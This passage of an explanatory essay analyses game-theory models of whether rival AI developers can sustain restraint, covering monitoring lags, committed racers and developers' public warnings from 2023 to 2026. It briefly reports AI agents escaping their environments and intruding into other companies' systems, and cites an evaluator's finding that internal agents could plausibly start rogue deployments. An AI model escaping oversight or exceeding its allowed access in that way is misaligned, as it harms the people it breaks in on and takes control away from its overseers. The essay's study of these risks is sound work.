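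### What could narrow the disagreement

Developers don't need to agree completely. If B raised its estimate from 35 to 41, joint restraint would become an equilibrium, though B would need to be 90% confident that A would keep to it. Small changes in belief near the threshold can therefore matter a lot.

Argument alone may not change experts' opinions much. Field had the experts in his survey read either a short passage on technological risks or, for comparison, an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions moved only slightly, and the change was not clearly due to the reading. However, a few minutes with one text is a weak test, and only 87 people got past that part of the survey.

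Longer discussion can at least show people what they disagree about. In April and May 2023, researchers brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. But *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives much closer median forecasts, 40% and 30%, for a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years. So much of their disagreement seems to have been about how soon disaster might come and how bad it would be. Sceptics who expect trouble only in the distant future still have little reason to stop AI development now.

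Shared evaluations should work better in theory, because they give developers the evidence itself, not just one another's conclusions. In Aumann's example, people who share the results of all their tosses agree at once, while people who share only their estimates may need several rounds. In practice, AI tests may settle narrower questions than how likely a catastrophe is. The computer scientist Dawn Song, commenting on *Pacing the Frontier*, says that two evaluations, CyberGym and ExploitGym, show that AI agents can find and exploit real software vulnerabilities. Two developers could accept this result and still disagree about whether such agents might escape human control. There seems to be no direct evidence that shared tests have brought rival developers' estimates of the risk of catastrophe closer together.

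Published incidents have a somewhat better record of reducing disagreement. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. After further intrusions by agents from Anthropic and Meta, industry leaders called for a slower pace, but the Trump administration rejected a slowdown. The incidents may have brought some developers' views closer together, but several of these leaders had warned of the danger for years, and nobody measured their beliefs before and after. The companies and the government still disagreed. Forecasters also disagree about how much warnings help, though some on the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

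Developers could also agree in advance on a test and on which results would change their minds. Participants in the 2023 collaboration tried something similar when they looked for near-term questions whose answers would shift their forecasts. Agreeing in advance would make it harder for a developer to explain away an unwelcome result, although it hasn't been shown to work between competing companies. For example, B might agree to treat C as above 40 if an AI copied itself to outside computers during a test. But if B still privately believed that C was 35, it would gain by racing in secret while A held back.

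## Hidden progress and the time it takes to notice a defection

Developer B, which believed C was only 35, would gain 0.5 by racing in secret while A held back. If A noticed and raced in the next round, B would lose 8 in that round. So if the two expect to keep dealing with each other, B should race in secret only if it thinks the chance that A will notice is below one in 16. If developers can see what their rivals are doing, they may not need to agree so closely on how dangerous racing is.

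Rivals might notice a defection too late. A company can train a system and use it internally for months before outsiders know that it exists, and by then the company may have a lead that its rivals can't close. Racing in response would then do them little good, so the threat of it would no longer deter the company.

### Two developers and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers that care only about their own profits. At every moment, each developer chooses a speed from zero (a complete pause) to one (the fastest possible), and its capability is the sum of its progress so far. As safety research advances, the highest safe level of capability rises at a fixed speed g, between zero and one. There is no risk while the more advanced developer stays at or below this threshold. Above it, a disaster could happen at any time and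 would permanently end both developers' profits. Pausing removes this risk only once safety has caught up.

Besides g, the outcome depends on four quantities:

- **α** is how fast a developer's profit grows as its own capability increases.
- **β** is how fast its profit shrinks as its rival's capability increases. It is smaller than α, so both developers earn more if they advance together.
- **r** is the discount rate, or how quickly future profits lose value in the developer's eyes.
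- **The effective hazard** is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race from the safety threshold exactly as costly as the real risk does, which may rise as the race goes on.

In this paper, *pacing* means advancing at exactly the speed of safety. In one example, α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3. If both developers race instead of pacing, their capabilities grow faster by 0.5, which adds (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 to the growth rate of their profits. Both prefer a joint race to joint pacing when the effective hazard is below 0.5, because it is then too small to cancel this gain.

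A developer that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more. The rival's progress hurts it either way, so it loses (1 − g)α = 1 from its growth rate. These two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions:

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing from a level start |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
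| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not a policy of always racing |

The results in this table are for developers that respond only to the current state of play, not to a rival's past behavior. For the last row, Fudenberg and Koh show that always racing stops being an equilibrium above the second cutoff, because a developer with a lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. That doesn't prove that two developers who start level will pace.

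Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because developers then give up less growth by pacing. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. This is a reason for developers to share safety research even if they share nothing else.

### What a leader loses by slowing down alone

Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9, in the middle region. One developer is exactly at the safety threshold, with a capability of 0.2, and its rival is at 0.1. If the leader races, its future profits are worth 0.3448 times its current rate of profit. If it paces, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too. Pacing has given the leader a short period of safety but lost it the lead, and its future profits are worth 0.3396 times its current rate of profit, about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

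But if the rival starts pacing once it has caught up, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370 to the leader, or 7% more than racing. So the leader should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will join it. This threshold is low because the leader can see at once whether the rival has joined, and can start racing again if not.

### How the threat of a race sustains restraint

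The middle region would be a prisoner's dilemma if developers had to choose once and for all. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and both developers starting at the threshold, the model's formulas give one of them these payoffs, again as multiples of its current rate of profit:

| | Rival always paces | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| **Always pace** | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| **Always race** | 0.417 | 0.345 |

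Racing is better in both columns. But if a rival can see the race begin and join it immediately, a developer that breaks away gets 0.345 instead of 0.417, less than the 0.400 it already had. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the GRIM strategy, under which any breach triggers a permanent race, can then sustain permanent pacing throughout the middle region.

No third party is needed to enforce the threat to race in response to a defection, because once one developer is racing, the other does best to race too. Many social norms lack this advantage, since people who punish a breach often lose something by doing so.

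Relying on this threat is still dangerous, because carrying it out exposes everybody to the disaster the developers were trying to avoid. Developers in the model never mistake pacing for racing, but real developers might, and under GRIM a single false alarm would start a permanent race. Fudenberg and Koh also describe a more forgiving equilibrium, in which the developer that is behind races until it catches up, the leader may slow down to wait, and both pace once they are level.

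Even this doesn't always lead back to safety. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two level developers will pause for safety to catch up only if that takes less than about 0.12 units of time. If they are further beyond the threshold, both prefer to race for ever, since they would face the risk throughout the pause and lose growth as well. Each is better off racing by its own accounts, so this isn't a failure to coordinate. If a shared understanding came late, developers could therefore have no selfish reason left to stop. They might also cooperate in ways that are bad for everyone else. If they are patient enough, they can earn more by taking turns to race beyond the threshold than by pacing.

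### How late is too late

Suppose a new model stays hidden for a time L after a developer builds it. In Fudenberg and Koh's version, the model earns nothing and creates no risk until the developer deploys it, and rivals see it only then. A developer that starts racing today therefore races for a time L before its rival responds. By then it has a hidden lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps because both developers are now racing at full speed.

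With a constant hazard of 0.9, the calculation goes like this:

1. **While the rival is still pacing,** the racer's expected profits shrink in present value at a rate of r − α + βg + 0.9 = 2.4. This period contributes (1 − e<sup>−2.4L</sup>)/2.4.
2. **After the rival starts racing,** they shrink at a rate of r − α + β + 0.9 = 2.9. Allowing for the lead, this period contributes e<sup>−2.4L</sup>/2.9.
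3. **The total** is about 0.417 − 0.072e<sup>−2.4L</sup>. Pacing is worth 0.4, so secret racing pays if L is more than about 0.61.

The longest lag that still allows pacing depends heavily on the hazard:

| Hazard | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.50 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The units of time don't correspond to months, but for a sense of scale, a race above the threshold at a hazard of 0.9 has a 42% chance of ending in disaster within 0.61 units. If progress, risk and discounting all ran twice as fast, the limit in months would halve, so developers would have to notice breaches sooner as AI research sped up.

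At a hazard of 1 or more, a developer wouldn't want to race even if its rival would never find out. Keeping a pause then doesn't require monitoring, but a pause still isn't guaranteed. A joint race from a level start is also an equilibrium for any lag and any hazard, because a developer that slowed down alone would lose profits without making the frontier any safer. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) showed earlier that slow news of a rival's decision to stop can also keep both developers racing forever.

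### Lags in practice

Some lags between a model's development and its release have been long. The blogger miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch. But restraint depends on when rivals find out about a model, which may be well before most customers can use it. According to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), companies released several models in early 2026, including Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations. Rivals may never find out about a system that a company uses only internally.

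The assumption that hidden models are harmless is more doubtful. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside such companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, in which agents run on their own without anyone knowing.

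If a hidden model were as dangerous as a deployed one, a secret racer in the example would face a hazard of 0.9 from the start, before it earned anything extra. Secret racing would then be a mistake however long rivals took to notice. So a developer that understands the danger of its own internal models has less reason to cheat. But the mathematical model omits the use of a hidden system to speed up research. If that let a developer advance faster than its rivals' top speed, its lead would grow more quickly than L(1 − g), and would keep growing after the rivals had noticed.

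### A window that shrinks during a pause

Developers who can detect a breach in time when a pause begins may not be able to later. The economist Li Gan describes a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it (*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026)). Both stop improving their models, but they keep acquiring chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that secretly resumes work at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped. If it resumes after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. Detecting a breach ten months after it starts would therefore be soon enough at the beginning of the pause but too late for a breach that starts a year in.

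Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for joint restraint, 3.2 for a secret advance that its rival doesn't answer in time, 1 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival catches a secret advance in time with probability x, the cheating country's expected payoff is x + 3.2(1 − x), which is no better than the 2.5 from restraint once x reaches 32%. This is encouraging because inspectors wouldn't have to find everything. But a 32% chance of detection only makes cheating unattractive, and a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

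As the window shrinks, keeping the chance of detection at 32% takes more and more monitoring. After about 19 months in the example, the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving that cost would extend this to almost 32 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

These dates aren't forecasts, because Gan had no evidence to base the countries' payoffs on. They also depend on treating the moment when the follower overtakes the frozen leader as decisive. In the simulation, a leader that failed to notice the follower's advance for the whole three-year pause would still reach the final milestone first after restarting. If only the final milestone mattered, the follower would have no reason to advance secretly. The general point that a pause on models becomes harder to police as chips accumulate seems likely to hold up, and it is an argument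 for limiting chips too or for reviewing the terms often.

### When knowing a rival's position makes things worse

Although all this suggests that developers should be as open as possible, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found a "curse of too much information", in which teams that know more about one another's capabilities take more risks.

In their model, each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, builds the first powerful AI. The safety level is also the probability that this AI works as intended and doesn't cause a disaster. A safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. The formulas give these chances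 of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities up to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities up to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, a team that knows only its own capability is completely safe if its capability is 2 or more, because it is already fairly likely to win. Two teams with capabilities of 3.8 and 3.6 would therefore take no risks. If they could see how close they were, the leader would cut its safety to 0.2, the size of its lead, and there would be an 80% chance of disaster. But if the capabilities were 1.2 and 0.1, the leader would be completely safe if it knew how weak its rival was, and would choose a safety level of only 0.6 if it didn't.

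Public information is safer than private in the second row, where teams are less hostile and taking risks counts for more than ability, so keeping capabilities private isn't always better. Complete ignorance is safest in both rows, but a developer can hardly avoid knowing something about its own models.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the same basic model. Luck matters less the higher the race's "decisiveness", m. In an even contest, a state that cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 52% if m is 1, to 65% if m is 6 and to 88% if m is 20.

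When the model includes luck, public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In the paper's main example, private information becomes safer at about m = 6. When luck matters a lot, two states that learn they are close still gain little by cutting corners, and public information keeps states from gambling out of a mistaken fear that they are behind.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles rapidly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate information might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed the Americans that a close rival had beaten them, and they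 hurried to catch up.

These cases show that both effects are possible, but they are weak evidence for the model. The authors picked them to illustrate it, and nobody measured how much risk either side took. The missile race was also partly about building more of an existing weapon, which the authors distinguish from a race to invent a new one.

It isn't clear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as the remaining steps become clearer. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing results on nuclear fission. Within a few years the Americans could forecast when they would have a bomb, and they worked in secret at full speed. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to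 14. A seven-month gap might be reassuring in a race that will take decades, but if both sides thought the finish was a year away, publicising the gap could be dangerous.

### The danger, the position and the compliance of a rival

The disagreement about openness mostly disappears once we specify what developers are open about. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side chooses only once. It may know where its rival stands, but it can't observe and respond to the rival's next move, so the information can't help it keep an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say that information may have different effects when states can make agreements.

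Evidence about the *danger* helps restraint if it shows that the risk is higher than developers thought. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, racing is the only possible outcome when developers estimate the hazard at 0.4, but pacing becomes possible if evidence raises their estimate to 0.75. Evidence that the risk is lower could have the opposite effect.

Information about a rival's *position* is useful when a frightened developer learns that it isn't behind, but harmful when two developers near the end of a decisive race learn that they are level.

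Information about a rival's *compliance* makes the threat of a renewed race effective because it shortens the time in which a secret racer can build a lead. In these models, faster news of a breach makes restraint easier to sustain, except when developers doubt one another's rationality, a case the next section discusses.

Developers that want restraint should therefore try to show that they are complying without revealing more than necessary about their position. Publishing test scores for an unreleased model does the reverse, because rivals learn how good the model is but not whether the company is training a better one. A check that no data centre has run a training job above an agreed size would be closer to what they need. Compliance and position are hard to separate completely. An inspector who counts a country's chips also learns how fast it could break out of the agreement. Gan cites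 research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency that would prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within companies could shorten the lag without telling rivals everything.

### Shared understanding without verification

Better understanding of the danger can make up for some delay in noticing a defection. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, raising both developers' estimate of the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times as long. But as long as the hazard is below 1, developers who could hide a defection for long enough would still race, even if they fully understood the danger and knew that their rivals did too.

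Verification is unnecessary only if each developer expects that racing alone would leave it worse off, even with no chance of discovery. In the numerical game, this means both developers must estimate that C is above 40. Each must also be confident enough that the other shares this view, and without verification it would have to base that confidence on what its rival says.

Even without inspections, developers would learn something about each other's work from product launches, departing staff and large construction projects. That might be enough to deter a developer with little to gain by cheating, such as B with its one-in-16 threshold. It would work best for an agreement not to release certain systems, which a company can't break in secret. An agreement not to build them, or not to use them for internal research, would be much harder to maintain on trust alone, and METR's findings suggest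 that some of the danger already begins at those stages.

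## Developers who would race whatever the others do

Some developers might be *committed racers*, meaning they would race whatever the others do, even if they could see at once that every rival had stopped. Careful developers may race in response, even if they only suspect that such a rival exists.

### Why a developer might never hold back

A developer may race because it thinks the danger is small. In the numerical game, it believes C is below 40, so racing looks best to it whatever its rivals do. Physicists on the Manhattan Project disagreed about whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Polborn recounts that Hans Bethe was convinced it couldn't, while Enrico Fermi joked on the way to the first test that he put the chance of such a "miracle" at about 10%. The more developers there are judging a danger separately, the more likely it is that one of them will underestimate it,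 a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Better evidence might change that developer's mind, so shared understanding can influence this kind of committed racer the most.

Another developer may understand the danger and still think the prize is worth it. Suppose winning alone is worth 15 to it instead of 10. At C = 45, it expects 10.5 from racing against a restrained rival and 6 from restraint, and it wouldn't match the rival's restraint until C reached 90. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was lagging behind a rival. That is a conjecture about future officials, but people do seem to change how much risk they will accept. Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project leader, first thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, but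 later settled on a limit of about three in a million. In the laboratory race between two companies, players' appetite for risk didn't predict unsafe moves, so what a developer thinks it could win may matter more.

Third, a developer may fear losing as much as it fears catastrophe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes this as the extreme case of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a developer with maximum enmity considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Tan argues that developers who think coming second would be infinitely bad will drop their safeguards to go faster.

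However, a developer like this would stop racing if it were almost certain that everyone else had, so it isn't quite a committed racer and verification could still help. Suppose C is 45 and losing the race also costs the developer 45. If its rival races, restraint gives it −49.5. Racing gives it an even chance of winning 10 or losing 45, less its share of the catastrophe, or −26.5 on average. Racing is then better by 23. If its rival holds back, restraint is better by 0.5, because the developer can't lose to a rival that isn't racing. It therefore needs to be about 98% confident (23/23.5) that its rival will hold back before it does the same.

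The only developer that neither evidence nor verification could deter is one that would risk everyone's survival to win even if nobody else were racing. Such developers may be very rare. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" to hear that a nuclear reaction might consume the Earth, and Polborn cites this as one reason Germany didn't pursue a bomb. A minister's memoir is weak evidence, but it suggests that someone can want to dominate the world and still not want to destroy it.

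### One racer among several developers

Now suppose there are N developers and one racer is enough to spoil restraint, so that each developer's payoffs depend only on whether any of its rivals races. A developer that would like to hold back must then be confident in all N − 1 rivals at once. If each rival has an independent chance ε of being a committed racer, and all the others hold back, the condition for restraint is

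(1 − ε)<sup>N − 1</sup> ≥ p\*.

Suppose there are ten developers and the required confidence is 0.5. If each rival has a 5% chance of being a committed racer, the chance that none of the nine is one is 0.95<sup>9</sup>, or 0.63, which is high enough for restraint. If each has a 10% chance, that figure falls to 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or 0.39, which is too low. The table gives the highest chance of a given rival being a committed racer that still allows restraint.

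| Developers | C = 42 (p\* = 0.8) | C = 45 (p\* = 0.5) | C = 48 (p\* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 11% | 29% | 55% |
| 5 | 5% | 16% | 33% |
| 10 | 2% | 7% | 16% |

Much of the harm comes from developers suspecting that others are committed racers. When ε is 10%, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten developers is a committed racer, but even then they all race.

Two of the assumptions matter a lot. If the rivals' reasons for racing are so closely related that either all of them are committed racers or none is, the chance that nobody races is 90% however many rivals there are. The other assumption is whether each additional racer adds to the danger. In the first version of the game it does, so developers hold back even alongside a racer if C is above 50. In the version where a second racer adds no risk, ten developers facing an ε of 10% would hold back only if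 C were at least 119, and no value of C would be enough if they knew that one of them was a committed racer.

Developers can't easily learn ε by watching a race, because firms that race only because others do, like some in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, look just like committed racers. One way for a developer to tell them apart is to stop racing and see which firms also stop.

### What happens if everyone can see who stops

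Fudenberg and Koh study this case in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, each of two firms advances at the same speed until it decides to stop for good. (In their later model, described in the last section, developers could slow down and speed up again.) A firm that has stopped keeps earning money from the technology it already has, but less and less as its rival pulls ahead. The danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so the danger lasts until both firms have stopped.

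Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and that it is common knowledge that both are rational. Fudenberg and Koh prove that every equilibrium then stops at or before a fixed ceiling. The ceiling is the point at which a firm would stop if it believed its rival's technology was frozen at its current level. The proof works backwards:

1. If one firm has stopped by the time the other reaches the ceiling, the other wants to stop too, because further progress no longer justifies the risk.
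2. Each firm therefore knows at the ceiling that its rival will follow if it stops.
3. Stopping together is better than racing on, so neither firm goes any further.

The argument extends to any number of firms. The result is much more hopeful than that of the one-shot coordination game, where a joint race was always also an equilibrium. Here a firm can lead by example, and its rival can see that it has stopped permanently. The result probably depends on firms being unable to restart, since in Fudenberg and Koh's later model a race can continue even when developers observe each other instantly.

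The ceiling may also be dangerously high. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 from its own progress and shrink at a rate of 0.25 from its rival's. The rate of disaster starts at 0.1 and grows at a rate of 0.4. The firms stop when the rate of disaster reaches 0.5, after about four units of time, and by then the chance that a disaster has occurred is 63%. Both would have preferred to stop together when the rate reached 0.25 and that chance was 31%. Between those two rates, they are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, because each wants to go on even if the other stops.

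If the danger remained after both firms stopped, stopping would protect them only from further increases in risk. Fudenberg and Koh show in an appendix that a ceiling can still exist, but only if the danger rises quickly enough. In this example the danger rises too slowly, so there would be no ceiling.

### What happens if news is slow

Now suppose that when one firm stops, its rival finds out only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped falls behind and is still exposed to the danger. If the delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium in which disaster is certain. Stopping together remains an equilibrium.

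If the profit rates stay the same, the rate of disaster is 1, and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.3, Fudenberg and Koh's formula puts that average delay at five units of time. At that rate of disaster, there is a 63% chance of catastrophe within a single unit, so news would have to be extremely slow for two firms sure of each other's rationality to race forever.

Faster news rules out an endless race, but then each firm would rather stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped, so both may go past the ceiling while they wait. Fudenberg and Koh show that when news is fast enough, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

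### Three regions of trust

The outlook is worse if each firm thinks the other might be what Fudenberg and Koh call a "crazy type", which never stops. They mean an irrational firm, but a firm committed to racing for coherent reasons would have the same effect.

If the average delay is two units and the other numbers are unchanged, a rational firm can expect these payoffs, as multiples of its current rate of profit. In the second row, a rational rival stops immediately.

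| The firm's plan | If the rival is rational | If the rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the same moment as a rational rival | 3.33 | 0.65 |
| Race until it learns that the rival has stopped | 2.05 | 0.95 |
| Stop first, and let a rational rival follow once it notices | 1.30 | 0.65 |
| Race forever | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Suppose rational firms are expected to stop today. Compared with waiting for confirmation, stopping gains a firm 1.28 if its rival is rational and costs it 0.31 if not. It should therefore stop only if it thinks there is at least a 19% chance that its rival is rational. If instead neither firm expects the other to make a move, stopping first gains 0.35 over racing forever if the rival is rational, and again costs 0.31 if not. That requires a belief of at least 47%. So there are three regions:

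- **Below 19%,** every equilibrium is an endless race. Two rational firms that would both love to stop carry on until disaster.
- **From 19% to 47%,** stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria.
- **Above 47%,** it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms simply to race forever. Two rational firms might still never stop, but the chance of this is at most 35% if each is 60% sure of the other, and at most 5% if each is 80% sure.

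A firm in this example can think its rival will probably never stop and still do best by stopping. This is partly because the danger is so great. If the rate of disaster were 0.6 instead of 1, the two boundaries would rise to 64% and 90%. A shared belief that the danger is severe can therefore make up for a good deal of distrust.

The result covers only two firms. With nine rivals, any one of which could keep the danger going, a firm would presumably care about the chance that all nine are rational. Even if each is 92% likely to be rational, that chance is about 47%.

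### Why faster news can hurt before it helps

Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster detection can make things worse. Suppose each firm thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is rational. If detection takes two units of time on average, that chance is just high enough for the firms to stop together.

If the delay falls to one unit, a firm loses less by waiting for confirmation. Stopping on the agreed date now gains it only 0.93 over waiting if its rival is rational, which is too little to justify a 20% risk that the rival is not. But news still travels too slowly for stopping first to be worthwhile, so each firm waits for the other and every equilibrium is an endless race. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.48, because a rational rival would then follow quickly enough.

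This is only a limited argument against monitoring. In the example, faster news can remove every chance of stopping only if the firms' belief in each other's rationality is between about 16% and 27%. If they trust each other more than that, endless racing is never the only equilibrium. If their belief is below about 11%, they race to disaster even when news is instant, so monitoring can't replace a minimum level of trust.

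### How one reckless developer sets the standard

Even a developer that isn't committed to racing can lead the others to loosen their safety restrictions. In Polborn's model, where the least restrained player determines the risk for everyone, all players end up with equally loose restrictions even if their preferences differ. A player with tighter restrictions than a rival's can improve its chance of winning by loosening them, and this adds no risk because the rival's restrictions already determine the level of danger. It therefore keeps loosening them until they match the rival's.

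How far this goes depends only on the player that values winning most. Polborn measures that value relative to what the player would lose in a catastrophe. Compton's first reaction to the atmospheric risk was that no victory could justify any risk of ending humanity, which would correspond to a value of zero.

Polborn's formula shows how much one player can raise the risk of catastrophe. Suppose two players compete, the one with 10% stronger technology wins 57% of the time, and the risk rises in proportion to the technology's strength. If both value winning at 1% of what they would lose in a catastrophe, the safest equilibrium carries a 0.7% risk. If one of them values winning at 50% instead, the risk rises to 23%. The careful player then chooses the same restrictions as its reckless rival, even though its own preferences haven't changed.

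This makes the fifth premise harder to defend. Von Wendt worried about people who want to build an uncontrollable AI, but in Polborn's model, a developer only somewhat keener to win than the rest can undo most of the others' caution. However, the model leaves out any way for careful developers to respond, such as by threatening to loosen their own restrictions if a rival does. It also assumes that a careful developer's restraint makes nobody safer, which is too pessimistic if every additional reckless system adds to the danger.

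### Few developers and distant laggards

One reply is that very few developers can reach the frontier. Root, for example, models the race as a contest between two main actors, the United States and China. If that count is right, restraint at C = 45 can survive a 50% chance that the rival is a committed racer. With ten developers, it can survive only a 7% chance that each rival is one. But each country contains several companies, and a government that made them all stop would be enforcing restraint.

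Models of the race differ on whether having fewer developers makes it safer. *A model of AI development* reports that Armstrong and colleagues found extra teams can increase the danger, but in Polborn's model, extra players make the safest equilibrium safer. If the player keenest to win values winning at 10% of its loss from a catastrophe, the risk in that equilibrium falls from 6.7% with two players to 2.6% with ten.

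However, Polborn keeps the keenest player's preferences fixed as the number of players grows, whereas a larger group is more likely to include someone extreme. If the keenest of the ten valued winning at 50%, the risk would be 11%, higher than with the original two. So having few developers probably does help, mainly because it makes it less likely that one of them is reckless.

A committed racer may also matter less if it is far behind. In an earlier version of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh point out that only the leader's technology determines whether the world crosses the unknown threshold for disaster. A laggard adds no new risk while its technology is at a level the leader has already passed safely. The leaders could then stop for a while without worrying about the laggard.

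This reply holds only while the gap lasts. Epoch AI puts the average gap between American and Chinese models at seven months, which would not give the leaders much time unless the laggard depended on copying them and slowed down when they did. The reply also depends on a level of capability being safe with a careless developer if it is safe with a careful one. A laggard that skips the leader's precautions could cause a disaster with a less advanced system. A laggard close behind is more worrying still, because it has a realistic chance of winning.

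### Why a tipping point may not help

People who hope that restraint will spread sometimes point out that a group can change its conventions without converting everyone first. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs and each suggested a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name.

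The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. When confederates made up less than 25% of the group, an average of only 6% of the other participants had switched by the final round. When they made up 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% had switched. In one of the five comparisons, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

So a committed minority is enough to change a convention of this kind. Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to be universal. In their model, the tipping point is higher when people remember more of their past interactions, though it stays well below half.

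AI developers who stopped and publicly refused to resume would not be in the same position as the confederates in the naming game, because participants in that game benefit each time they meet somebody who uses the same name. If nine people in a group of ten have adopted the new name, each of them matches with eight of the other nine. The one who refuses mostly harms himself, so he has a strong reason to give in.

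If a single racer is enough to cause the catastrophe, nine of ten developers who hold back may be no safer than if they had all raced. The tenth has no reason to join them, because their restraint has improved its chance of winning. Restraint therefore works only if all ten hold back. A stubborn minority can overturn any convention, so it could overturn one of restraint. Confederates in the experiment had to make up a quarter of the group to overturn a convention, but one committed racer among ten developers might be enough.

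Tipping points could be more useful among the people a committed racer depends on. If enough engineers refused to work on a certain kind of system, others might come to see such work as disreputable and refuse too. Not everyone would have to refuse, since a company that lost most of its best staff would probably slow down even if its leaders didn't want to. Refusals would work less well against a developer that could offer its remaining staff a fortune, or one whose government could order them to stay.

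## What AI developers did as warnings spread, 2023 to 2026

People who run leading AI companies have been warning the public about AI since 2023. If shared understanding can restrain developers without enforcement, some developers should by now have held back because they expected others to do the same. The table lists the main warnings and the support each had from leading developers.

| Date | Warning | What its supporters wanted | Support from leading developers |
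|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Musk, shortly before he launched xAI |
| May 2023 | One-sentence statement on extinction | Making the risk a global priority | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis |
| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | A ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | None of these four |
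| January 2026 | Remarks at Davos | A pause or a slower pace, if everyone else agreed to it | Amodei and Hassabis |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Government help in developing the tools for a slowdown | Amodei, and senior scientists at several companies |
| September 2026 | Amodei's essay | Slower improvement of AI capabilities | All four |

### Agreement on the danger but not on a pause

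No leading developer paused after the 2023 letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Musk signed it and launched a competitor, xAI, a few months later. In May, the heads of three leading companies, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, all signed the statement on extinction. Each then knew that the other two had publicly acknowledged the danger, but all three kept racing.

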